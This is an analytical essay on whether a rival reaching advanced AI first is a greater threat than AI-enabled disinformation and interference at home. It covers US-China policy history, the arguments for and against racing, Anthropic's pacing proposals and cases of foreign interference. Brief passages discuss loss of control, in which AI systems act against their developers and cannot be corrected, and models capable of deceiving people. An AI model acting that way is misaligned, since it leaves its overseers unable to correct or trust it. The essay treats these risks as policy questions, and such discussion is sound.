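# The AI Race Between Great Powers: Is a Rival Building Advanced AI First a Greater Threat Than Disinformation and Interference at Home?

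## What an AI race between states means, and how the idea took hold

The AI race is the competition among states, above all the United States and China, to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," says Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, in a clip included in the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). Governments also face a domestic danger, since anyone who wants to deceive voters can now use AI to produce text, voices and pictures. Officials have limited money and attention, so they have to decide whether to worry more about a rival building advanced AI first or about disinformation and interference at home.

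People give four answers to this question. Many American officials believe that a rival reaching advanced AI first would be the gravest threat their country could face. Others think a country is in more danger from disinformation and interference at home. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing itself is the danger. And some specialists on China, including Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, think the phrase "AI race" lumps together several different contests, so there is no single race to win.

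### The terms

Strictly, an AI race is a competition in which states speed up AI development mainly to reach some capability before a rival does. Two countries that invest heavily in AI because it makes their factories cheaper to run are competing, but neither is racing unless the other's progress determines how fast it moves. An arms race is narrower, because it involves only rivals building up weapons or armed forces in response to each other. It also has no natural end. The United States and the Soviet Union added warheads for decades without either reaching a point at which it had won, whereas people who talk about an AI race often assume that such a point exists.

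Scholars of international relations explain many arms races by the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if nobody wants a war. If American leaders speed up a military AI programme purely out of fear of falling behind, Chinese leaders have to guess at the motive, and if they guess cautiously, they speed up too. AI may make the guessing harder than it was with older weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is not easy to count in the way planes and missiles are, and that researchers' assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often far off.

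The threshold people usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions of AGI are more demanding. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, defines AGI as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to superintelligence as defined above.

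The difference matters in practice because a government that aims to reach AGI first needs a way to tell when anyone has reached it. R. David Edelman, who was the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, told Brookings that no memo will announce AGI's arrival, and that one can argue a form of it already exists. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer that is openly critical of the race story, the Chinese wording suggests use across many sectors more than a threshold.

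Who builds AGI first could matter a great deal because AI systems that are good enough at AI research could help to build better ones, which would be better still at the research, and so on. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. If it ran fast, a country with a small capability lead (the distance between its best AI and another country's, usually stated in months) might go from AGI to superintelligence while its rival was still some way short of AGI. It might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry, for instance, that a superintelligent system could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that nothing gets through. The same loop could also end in loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act against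 their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. Experts dispute every step of this argument, including whether the loop would run fast.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that a domestic or foreign actor spreads on purpose. Foreign interference is covert or deceptive action by a foreign state to affect another country's politics. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. A local campaign that circulates a fake recording of its opponent is spreading disinformation, with no foreign state involved. A foreign intelligence service that secretly funds a party, or steals and leaks authentic emails, is interfering even if it spreads nothing false.

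The foreign and domestic threats also overlap. The state that might reach AGI first may also run influence operations, and better AI would presumably make those operations more effective. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress from 2019 to 2021, listed amplifying disinformation campaigns among the ways rivals might use AI, along with attacking infrastructure and waging war. Comparing the threats is therefore mostly a matter of deciding where a government should spend its next dollar or which law it should pass next, and some measures would help against both.

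### Four contests with one name

Officials, executives and journalists use "the AI race" to mean at least four different things, and they often switch between them within a paragraph.

In the race to AGI, the winner is whoever builds it first, and the competitors are companies more than governments. On the podcast, Chan called the American focus on AGI very strong, "if not obsession", and said that US laboratories are spending enormous sums on data centres because each wants to get there before the others. This domestic competition in turn affects how Americans talk about China.

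Of the four contests, the military race comes closest to a traditional arms race. It is about weapons, intelligence and command, and it does not require AGI, because armies can use narrower tools such as software that identifies vehicles in drone footage. Transformer traces how the idea of a military AI race took hold in the Pentagon and among its suppliers. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, urged technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI and warned of China's ambitions. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the defense contractor Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that fits new technology into war-fighting fastest and most effectively wins. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

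A country can also try to get ahead in adoption, by putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and government offices. A slightly weaker model used in a million firms may be worth more than the world's best model if few people can use the best one. China's AI+ Initiative, the government's main blueprint for AI, aims for this kind of adoption, and the country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Edelman says Americans look for benchmarks while the Chinese "are wiring the factory floor". But adoption has no finish line, and one side's gain need not be the other's loss. A hospital in Ohio loses nothing when a hospital in Chengdu reads scans faster. The word "race" fits this contest worst, although economic strength does turn into military strength in the long run.

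Market share is different again, because a customer who builds on one country's technology often does not build on the other's. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." Chinese companies compete for the same customers with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Edelman compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. He says some American firms have told him privately that they dislike running Chinese models but will do it anyway, because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. His account of private conversations suggests why firms are tempted, but not how many are. Edelman sees a precedent in 5G mobile networks, which the United States rolled out widely but with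 hardware that others had made.

An official's recommendations can reverse depending on which contest he has in mind. The clearest case is the sale of advanced chips. Someone who wants to reach AGI first would see selling China the chips that train frontier models (the most capable models existing at a given time) as helping a competitor, while someone who wants market share would worry that refusing to sell pushes Chinese firms to make their own chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sacks both appeal to the race with China, but Amodei has argued for tighter controls for the first reason, and Sacks has argued for the second reason that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips.

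### From China's 2017 plan to America's 2025 plan

American fear of losing such a race dates from 2017. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national strategy for AI. In DigiChina's English version, *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets out to build a first-mover advantage for China. It wanted China to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its target for the value of the core AI industry was 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion by 2030.

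The council also acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips and core algorithms, and wrote at length about ageing, health care, education and what it called social governance. Its text contained both a challenge to US power and an industrial policy for a country with an ageing population, but many in the US technology and defence worlds read it as a challenge. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS soon published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

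Six weeks after the plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren, in a lesson to open the school year, that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Writers on AI have repeated the line ever since, but they usually leave out what followed. As Meyer (2017) reported for *Fortune* in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Putin went on to say that nobody should win a monopoly and that Russia, if it led, would share what it knew with the whole world. Whether or not he meant the promise, he was warning against a single winner as well as describing one.

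The first large official US response came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In the commission's 2021 *Final Report*, the executive director describes the mission from Congress as maintaining the US advantage in AI. The commissioners said that China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

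In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls, legal limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that produce them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. According to Transformer, the controls stemmed partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. After ChatGPT, that belief spread among senior officials, as did the expectation that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly. The article argues that technology companies and their allies did much to introduce these ideas, so its account of motives calls for some caution. The sequence of events is not in doubt, and by the end of Biden's term his officials were describing their AI policy to reporters as an effort to keep China from reaching AGI first.

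The race to AGI then appeared by name in an official document. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress 32 recommendations. The first called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which gives an order priority over others. All 12 commissioners, Republican and Democratic appointees alike, voted for the report. The commission only advises, but Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two commissioners a few months later, described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration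 intended to regulate AI much.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could work through hard problems step by step. Sacks said that R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke the order because it had hamstrung American companies. Biden's officials had cited the race as a reason to hold China back, whereas Sacks used it to argue for freeing American firms from rules.

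Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and its measures include removing regulation, building data centres faster, discouraging the states from passing their own AI laws and buying more AI for the government, above all for the military. But the administration largely meant commercial dominance, with as much of the world as possible using American technology. Several of Trump's advisers did not think AGI was close, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent a harmful distraction. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the race that Washington talked about therefore became much less about AGI and more about market share.

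### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The general view, as the National Committee on United States–China Relations described it in June (NCUSCR, 2026), is that American companies still build the most capable models, while China is ahead in using AI in industry. Estimates of the American lead vary. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says that China trails "substantially", and Edelman has heard estimates of three, six and eighteen months. Chan cites estimates that US spending on data centres and computing will reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027. China has more spare electricity and is adding capacity faster, but export controls leave its laboratories short of computing power, even though Washington has loosened the rules several times and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Chinese open-weight models worry American companies. In July, *Why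 Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) discussed one of them, Kimi K3, and called the US–China contest arguably a bigger race than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. A month earlier, Chan had rejected "race" as an oversimplification. Beijing uses more restrained language, and its five-year plan, released in March, mentions only exploring paths to general AI. In September, Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the same month, according to Reuters, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

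## The case that a rival building advanced AI first is the gravest threat

Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is the short form of an argument that its supporters seldom write out in full. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it from what company heads, officials and investors have written. They reject the conclusion, but their reconstruction is fair, and they grant all the premises for a good part of the paper before they question any. The premises are:

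1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not gets a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage, and an authoritarian state would probably use it to dominate the rest.
4. A rival is already racing to AGI, or probably will.

Someone who believes all four claims has good reason to consider coming second the gravest threat a country faces, because a government that did so might lose the power to decide anything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum derive two priorities from the argument. A state should avoid slowing its own frontier development, whether through rules or voluntary restraint, and try to slow its competitors.

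### The support for each premise

Most of the testimony that AGI is close comes from people who are trying to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as confident that his company knows how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as expecting human-level AI in three to five years. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026, according to Semafor, he thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. These men run companies that become more valuable when people believe AGI is near, so their forecasts should be discounted somewhat. But university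 researchers with less to gain, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also take the prospect seriously.

AGI could lead to military dominance through its effect on the economy. It could do most or all of the work that people now do, including research, and many copies working together could speed up growth and invention enormously. The country that had it would then turn this wealth and technology into weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose *Situational Awareness* (2024) reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He compared the effect that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence could have to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology routed a very large Iraqi army in a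 100-hour ground campaign.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that AI provides a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if it does not, the countries that lose the race can hold out against the winner together and may eventually catch up. Losing would then be an ordinary setback, like falling behind in shipbuilding. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a newsletter essay on Amodei's proposals, complains that people who make the argument skip the steps between building better AI and gaining a decisive advantage. Armed drones, for example, also require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, which a better model does not supply by itself.

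The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives the bluntest account of what an authoritarian winner would do. He wrote in 2023 that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop", and that the greatest single risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues first that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, and second that even if those projects kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily. The first reason would hold even if Beijing had no hostile plans, but it depends on Chinese developers being more careless than American ones, which Amodei would have to show.

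The premise can also hold if there is some doubt about China's intentions. An opposing state that could overpower everyone else would be a grave threat whatever it currently planned, because its neighbours would depend on its continued goodwill. That reasoning is based on national self-interest and applies to any opponent. Anyone who argues that an American victory would be better for the world must also believe that a liberal democracy would be much less likely to abuse such power. Readers in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia may want more evidence for this than American readers do.

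Official documents tend to treat the last premise, that a rival is racing, as fact. The Review Commission's call for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project took it for granted. The AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Specialists dispute whether China is racing to AGI at all. But part of the argument holds even if it is not. A China that developed AI purely for its own economy, at its own speed, would still reach AGI first if the United States stopped. Bauschard, who is critical of almost everything else in the argument, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If China is not racing, however, the argument does not support acceleration, because the United States could stay ahead without speeding up.

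### How to stay ahead

People who accept some version of this argument disagree about what to do, and Amodei has offered the most developed plan. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

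The entente is attractive because, unlike most talk of winning, it describes how the race would end. But it depends on how the adversary reacts. If Chinese leaders saw a coalition building military superiority and cutting off their chips, they might accept its offer, or they might decide they had to act before the coalition was ready, which is the security dilemma again. The coalition would probably need a large lead to persuade them to accept, but a large lead would also frighten them more.

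Amodei still wants to deny China the means to catch up. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he used his September essay to call on governments to stop selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and prevent companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission. Distillation lets a follower catch up cheaply by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", a phrase similar to the Biden administration's.

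Trump also wants to stay ahead, but he is more willing to sell technology to China, as with Nvidia's H200 chips. NDTV reports that as of September his administration had held back from tougher action against smuggling through Southeast Asia and had not sanctioned Chinese companies found to have systematically distilled American models. This approach partly reflects Sacks's emphasis on market share and partly America's weak bargaining position. Beijing can restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones, and Chan told NDTV that many American data centres depend on Chinese components.

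Recent experience shows problems with both policies. Beijing has avoided buying H200s to develop its own chips, which weakens the case that sales will keep China dependent. Chinese companies have been renting the best American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, which a ban on exports to China does not stop.

It is also unclear whether the administration is making the four-premise argument at all. Several of Trump's advisers, as noted above, have doubted that AGI is close. Without that premise, the argument only supports selling more American technology. That may be good policy, but losing a market is far less serious than losing a country. Trump's own language in September was closer to the four-premise argument. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports him as saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to preserve the advantage.

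The sharper disagreement is about how fast to develop AI at home. Trump insists that the country must not lose and, according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*, called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". Leavy (2026) thinks Trump's instinct is right in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. There are also reasons to move fast that have nothing to do with China. If AI cures diseases, each year of delay means more deaths, and Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

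Amodei nevertheless wants to slow down. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that the United States then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He shares Trump's fear and concludes from it that a country should get ahead and then use some of its lead to be careful.

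### Can a lead buy safety?

A developer with a year's lead can stop for a month to examine a worrying result, but one who is level with a rival cannot easily do so, because the rival will take the lead. The objection that racing leaves little time for caution therefore becomes a reason for being ahead. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States a margin in which to get safety right. According to Bauschard's summary of Amodei's September essay, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing any more would let those projects pull ahead.

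A lead in the race improves safety only if researchers can use the extra time it gives them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common view among supporters of racing that research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) advances mostly when AI itself advances, since researchers need powerful systems to study and may later use them as research assistants. But someone who holds this view strongly cannot also say that a lead makes AI much safer, because researchers would achieve little by waiting. Amodei's answer is that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but makes sense now because researchers can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

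Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, reports Amodei as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, the United States could slow down until China caught up and still gain at most the lower end of the time he wants. Gaining the rest would require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because export controls held it back. His plan includes both, and on his own figures it could hardly work without them.

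A country in the lead would also have to know how large its lead is. Estimates run from three months to eighteen, so a government that spent six months on precautions would still be comfortably ahead if the highest were right but well behind if the lowest were. Some commentators think Amodei is too cautious about this. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger the Western lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also puts the lead higher than Amodei does, especially when measured by China's ability to advance the frontier itself rather than follow. They may be right, but a cautious government would still tend to plan on the low estimate, which leaves little time for precautions.

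America leads China by months, but individual companies decide how fast to develop AI, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone falls behind its American competitors long before China overtakes it. This is why Amodei wants companies to coordinate, though he concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would require government support.

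Anthropic's delays are a small test of whether a leading company will hold back. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the November plan (Parekh, 2026), the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, that would use up between a sixth and a half of a lead of six to twelve months. This overstates the loss from a single wait, since older models can keep helping with research, but the wait would recur with each new frontier model.

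So a company can choose to slow down, at least a little. But the wait it adopted on its own is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to impose, which suggests how far a firm thinks it can go alone. Nor did the United States give up much of its lead over China. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Karpf (2026) doubts that a company under such pressure should decide the pace at all. Investors did not seem to mind the November announcement. Parekh reports that the shares were up about 8% in early trading, though one morning's trading is very weak evidence. Amodei himself writes, in a line that thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

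A leader also has to notice danger in time and be able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research raises the level of capability a developer can handle safely, while ordinary AI research raises the level it has reached. Tests for dangerous capabilities help to show when the level reached is about to pass the safe one, but they are of little use unless the developer can then hold back, an ability Carlsmith calls capability restraint. Racing weakens that ability and also shortens the time available for study. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

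I think the deepest difficulty lies in the beliefs of the leader.

The more firmly a government believes that coming second means permanent subjection, the less willing it will be to give up any of its lead. If it wants a lead "as large as possible", no lead will ever be obviously big enough for it to slow down. A president who regards the warnings about AI's dangers as a conspiracy will see no reason to slow down. A lead gives a government time to be cautious, but it will use that time only if it fears losing control of AI about as much as it fears China, and has decided in advance what evidence would make it slow down.

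### Why disinformation ranks lower

Supporters of this case seldom discuss at length how the threat compares with disinformation. In his September essay, Amodei lists the serious risks of AI as loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and omits disinformation. But the reasons for ranking disinformation lower are fairly easy to find in the case's premises.

One argument for treating a rival's lead in AI as the graver threat is that societies recover from disinformation. If a faked recording swings an election, journalists can expose it, legislators can change the law, and voters can remove the winner a few years later. A country that lost to a power with a decisive strategic advantage might never recover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the fear that such a power would permanently dominate the world, end free elections and impose totalitarian control on the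 population. Because that harm would be permanent, it can be the graver threat even if its probability is modest and temporary harm from disinformation is nearly certain.

The probability of permanent subjection depends on all four premises. For illustration, someone might give the first premise a 70% chance of being true, and each later premise a 70% chance if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then about 24%, and a one-in-four chance of permanent subjection would justify giving it priority over almost everything else. If the same person gives the premise about decisive advantage only a 10% chance, the total falls to about 3%. That might still be alarming, but it would no longer be obvious that this threat should rank first.

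The other reason is that a rival with better AI would be better at manipulation. In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI to improve propaganda and surveillance, both of which autocrats rely on. On this view, disinformation is partly a consequence of falling behind, so a government that protects its lead also protects its voters. This is persuasive about a future in which one side has far more capable systems than the other, but less so about the present, because a foreign intelligence service does not need the world's best model to write false posts or clone a politician's voice, and a six-month American lead would not stop it from using a weaker one.

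The claim that societies recover also assumes that elections, courts and the press will keep working well enough to correct the damage. People who consider disinformation and interference the greater threat doubt that they will.

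## The case that disinformation and interference at home are the graver threat

Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge who led Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference in its elections, wrote in her January 2025 final report that information manipulation, "whether foreign or not", "poses the single biggest risk to our democracy". DFRLab notes in *An existential threat* (2025) that the inquiry found that foreign interference had only a small effect on federal results, though it may have affected the outcome in some smaller districts.

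Hogue worried less about interference changing who won seats than about its effect on how Canadians argue and govern. According to Global News, she reasoned that a healthy democracy depends on constant negotiation and compromise, which disinformation undermines by spreading distrust and division. If she is right, societies may not recover from this damage. Journalists can expose a fake recording and judges can rule on it, but that will do little good if much of the public no longer believes them.

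Hogue did not compare this danger with that of a rival building advanced AI first, so the claim that disinformation and interference at home are the graver threat goes further than hers. That claim can also mean several things.

### What "graver" can mean

The claim that the threat at home is graver may mean that this threat is more likely. Almost everyone would accept that, including people who want to race rivals to advanced AI, because disinformation and interference are already happening. But a likely harm can be small, so likelihood alone does little to show which threat is graver.

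Calling disinformation and interference at home the graver threat may mean that they are the nearer one, which is a reason to deal with them first if the threat of a rival building advanced AI can wait. This will persuade someone who expects AGI in 2045 but not someone who expects it in 2028, because a government that spent the two years before then on election security would have no time left to prepare for AGI.

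The most ambitious version of this case is that disinformation and interference at home would do more damage than a rival building advanced AI first. Since a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could subject the country permanently, supporters need to show either that such an advantage is very unlikely or that damage at home can also become permanent. Hogue's reasoning suggests how it might, since a population that no longer trusts its elections, courts or press has lost its means of repairing the damage. A domestic group might also use the confusion to take power and keep it.

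Finally, the claim may be that the threat at home is easier to remedy. The United States can decide what its own platforms must disclose and which of its own agencies to fund, but not how fast China develops AI. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection of short essays, Ryan Hass argues that the US export controls rested on a mistaken belief that Washington could control the pace of Chinese progress. This version of the claim is more about priorities than about which threat is graver, because a government might sensibly spend its next dollar on the smaller danger if the dollar achieves more there. It is also the easiest version to defend, because it does not require estimating the odds of world domination.

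### Who makes the comparison

Hardly anyone in public life compares these two threats directly. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media companies, comes close. "We beat China to social media," he told GZERO Media, and it made America "radically weaker". He expects the same to happen with AI if American companies rush products to the public without safeguards, in ways that harm mental health and critical thinking. His example suggests that a country can lead in a technology without benefiting from it. But Harris still wants America to compete with China over who applies and governs AI better, and he does not rank disinformation above a Chinese lead.

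An opinion article for Fox News does compare the dangers outright. Its author accepts that America's adversaries are already using AI against it, but says the greatest danger "lies closer to home". The danger he means, however, is that the United States, in order to win, will copy its adversary's methods of controlling people.

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA officer, has ranked a domestic threat first more than once. WCMU's *Elissa Slotkin says political division is the gravest national security threat* (2021) reports a speech she gave to her district a month after the attack on the Capitol. Later, as a senator, she said that the greatest security threat to the country "is not coming from abroad", according to News From The States, but this time she meant the shrinking middle class. In September 2025 she also called for a Manhattan Project-style effort to win the AI race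 with China, according to her office's *Slotkin Lays Out New Vision for American National Security*. These positions need not conflict. Pete Buttigieg expressed both concerns in a single answer at a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, quoted by The Intercept (2019). He warned that China's investment could soon put it far ahead of America in AI, and that its authoritarian model looked like an alternative because American divisions made democracy look chaotic.

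The full argument is therefore a reconstruction from people who each defend part of it, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### Why the home threat might come first

Disinformation is already happening. The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* (2025) describes pro-China bot accounts on Facebook and X that shared videos from an invented news outlet, Wolf News, in which AI-generated presenters attacked American failures such as gun violence. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. By contrast, no country has ever gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and Hass thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to.

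This suggests that the threat at home is more likely and more immediate, but it is little guide to how much damage each threat could do. The markets recovered as soon as people exposed the fake Pentagon picture, which is consistent with the view that societies can correct themselves. A danger also isn't unlikely just because it has no precedent, since no country had destroyed a city with a single bomb until the United States did so in 1945.

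One argument is that disinformation and interference damage a country's ability to act. In Ipsos' *Why polarization is our biggest security threat*, Slotkin says polarisation is the main threat to national security "because it completely freezes decision-making" and stops the United States from speaking abroad with one voice. A government needs some agreement on facts to pass laws, ask its people for sacrifices, and make promises that allies will believe. If half the country thinks a threat is invented, the next president may abandon the current one's promises.

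On this view, disinformation and interference at home are the graver threat because they weaken a country's defence against all the others, including a rival's AI. If citizens and officials cannot agree on which warnings are genuine, the country will handle threats such as China badly, and its government will be unable to use a lead in AI to make the technology safer.

The argument has two gaps. First, Slotkin was talking about division, and disinformation is only one of its possible causes. Americans would still disagree about abortion, immigration and taxes if every post they read were true, because they want different things. Second, American divisions have not stalled policy on China. The race is one of the few subjects on which a divided Washington agrees, as the Review Commission's unanimous vote illustrates.

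Censorship can also leave a government badly informed. Third Way, an American think tank, says in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* that China fears information that is too real, while America fears information that is too fake. It contrasts the attack on the Capitol, which it attributes partly to unchecked disinformation, with the 2022 protests against China's zero-Covid policy, which broke out partly because official accounts of the policy were so far from people's experience.

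A longer American lead in AI would not remove the threat at home, because the tools of deception are cheap and those who would interfere already have them. Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, told senators in 2024 that generative AI would lower the barrier to election interference for state and non-state actors with few resources, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

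Diana Fu, another of the Brookings contributors, writes that Beijing's experiments with AI-enabled election interference in the United States have been restrained compared with Moscow's. Yet China has far stronger AI than Russia, which suggests that how much a country interferes depends more on what its leaders want than on its place in the AI race. This could change if much more capable systems turned out to be much more persuasive, which experiments could test.

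### What counts as interference

Interference at home can come from foreign or domestic actors. If China is responsible, interference and Chinese AI are partly the same threat, since China can use its AI in influence operations.

The threats are separate only when the deception is purely domestic. If a candidate for governor in Ohio pays for a fake recording of her opponent, China's position in the AI race makes no difference to the voters who hear it, and the remedies lie in American courts, election law and the press. Foreign operations connect the two threats. Fu describes Chinese propaganda that blamed the Maui wildfires on an American weapons laboratory, and deepfakes of politicians Beijing dislikes. Governments can respond by exposing the accounts and punishing the state behind them.

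Foreign states often amplify what people at home are already saying. For example, an American might post a false story about ballots because he believes it, and thousands of fake accounts run from abroad might repost it. Officials can remove the accounts without infringing his right to speak, but his post stays up, and by then many other Americans may be repeating it. Nobody can say with much confidence how far the story would have spread without the fake accounts. Domestic and foreign actors may also work together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* report that an American who made deepfakes of Kamala Harris was working with Russian intelligence.

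A rival's progress in AI makes little difference to the interference it carries out by other means. In Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections, according to Fu, Beijing relied mainly on methods that did not involve AI-generated content, including economic inducements, pressure through the Chinese diaspora and long-cultivated ties with its targets. In the Foreign Interference Commission's final report, *Public Inquiry Into Foreign Interference in Federal Electoral Processes and Democratic Institutions*, Hogue calls foreign states' attempts to interfere "nothing new".

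### Whether racing makes the home threat worse

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that governments are increasing the danger at home in order to win abroad. He calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this reasoning, every extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risks, so a country should win first and deal with the risks later. Other writers dispute whether there is a race or whether cooperation would be better. Abiri accepts the aim of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. He thinks it would do so only if three assumptions all held, and that none does.

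Abiri questions whether a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He attributes the convergence to falling costs, published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs. If a lead lasts only months, a country that races for it accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

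The figures are weaker evidence than he suggests. Leaderboard percentages don't measure how far ahead one model is in time, and two models near full marks on a test will have similar scores even if one is much better.

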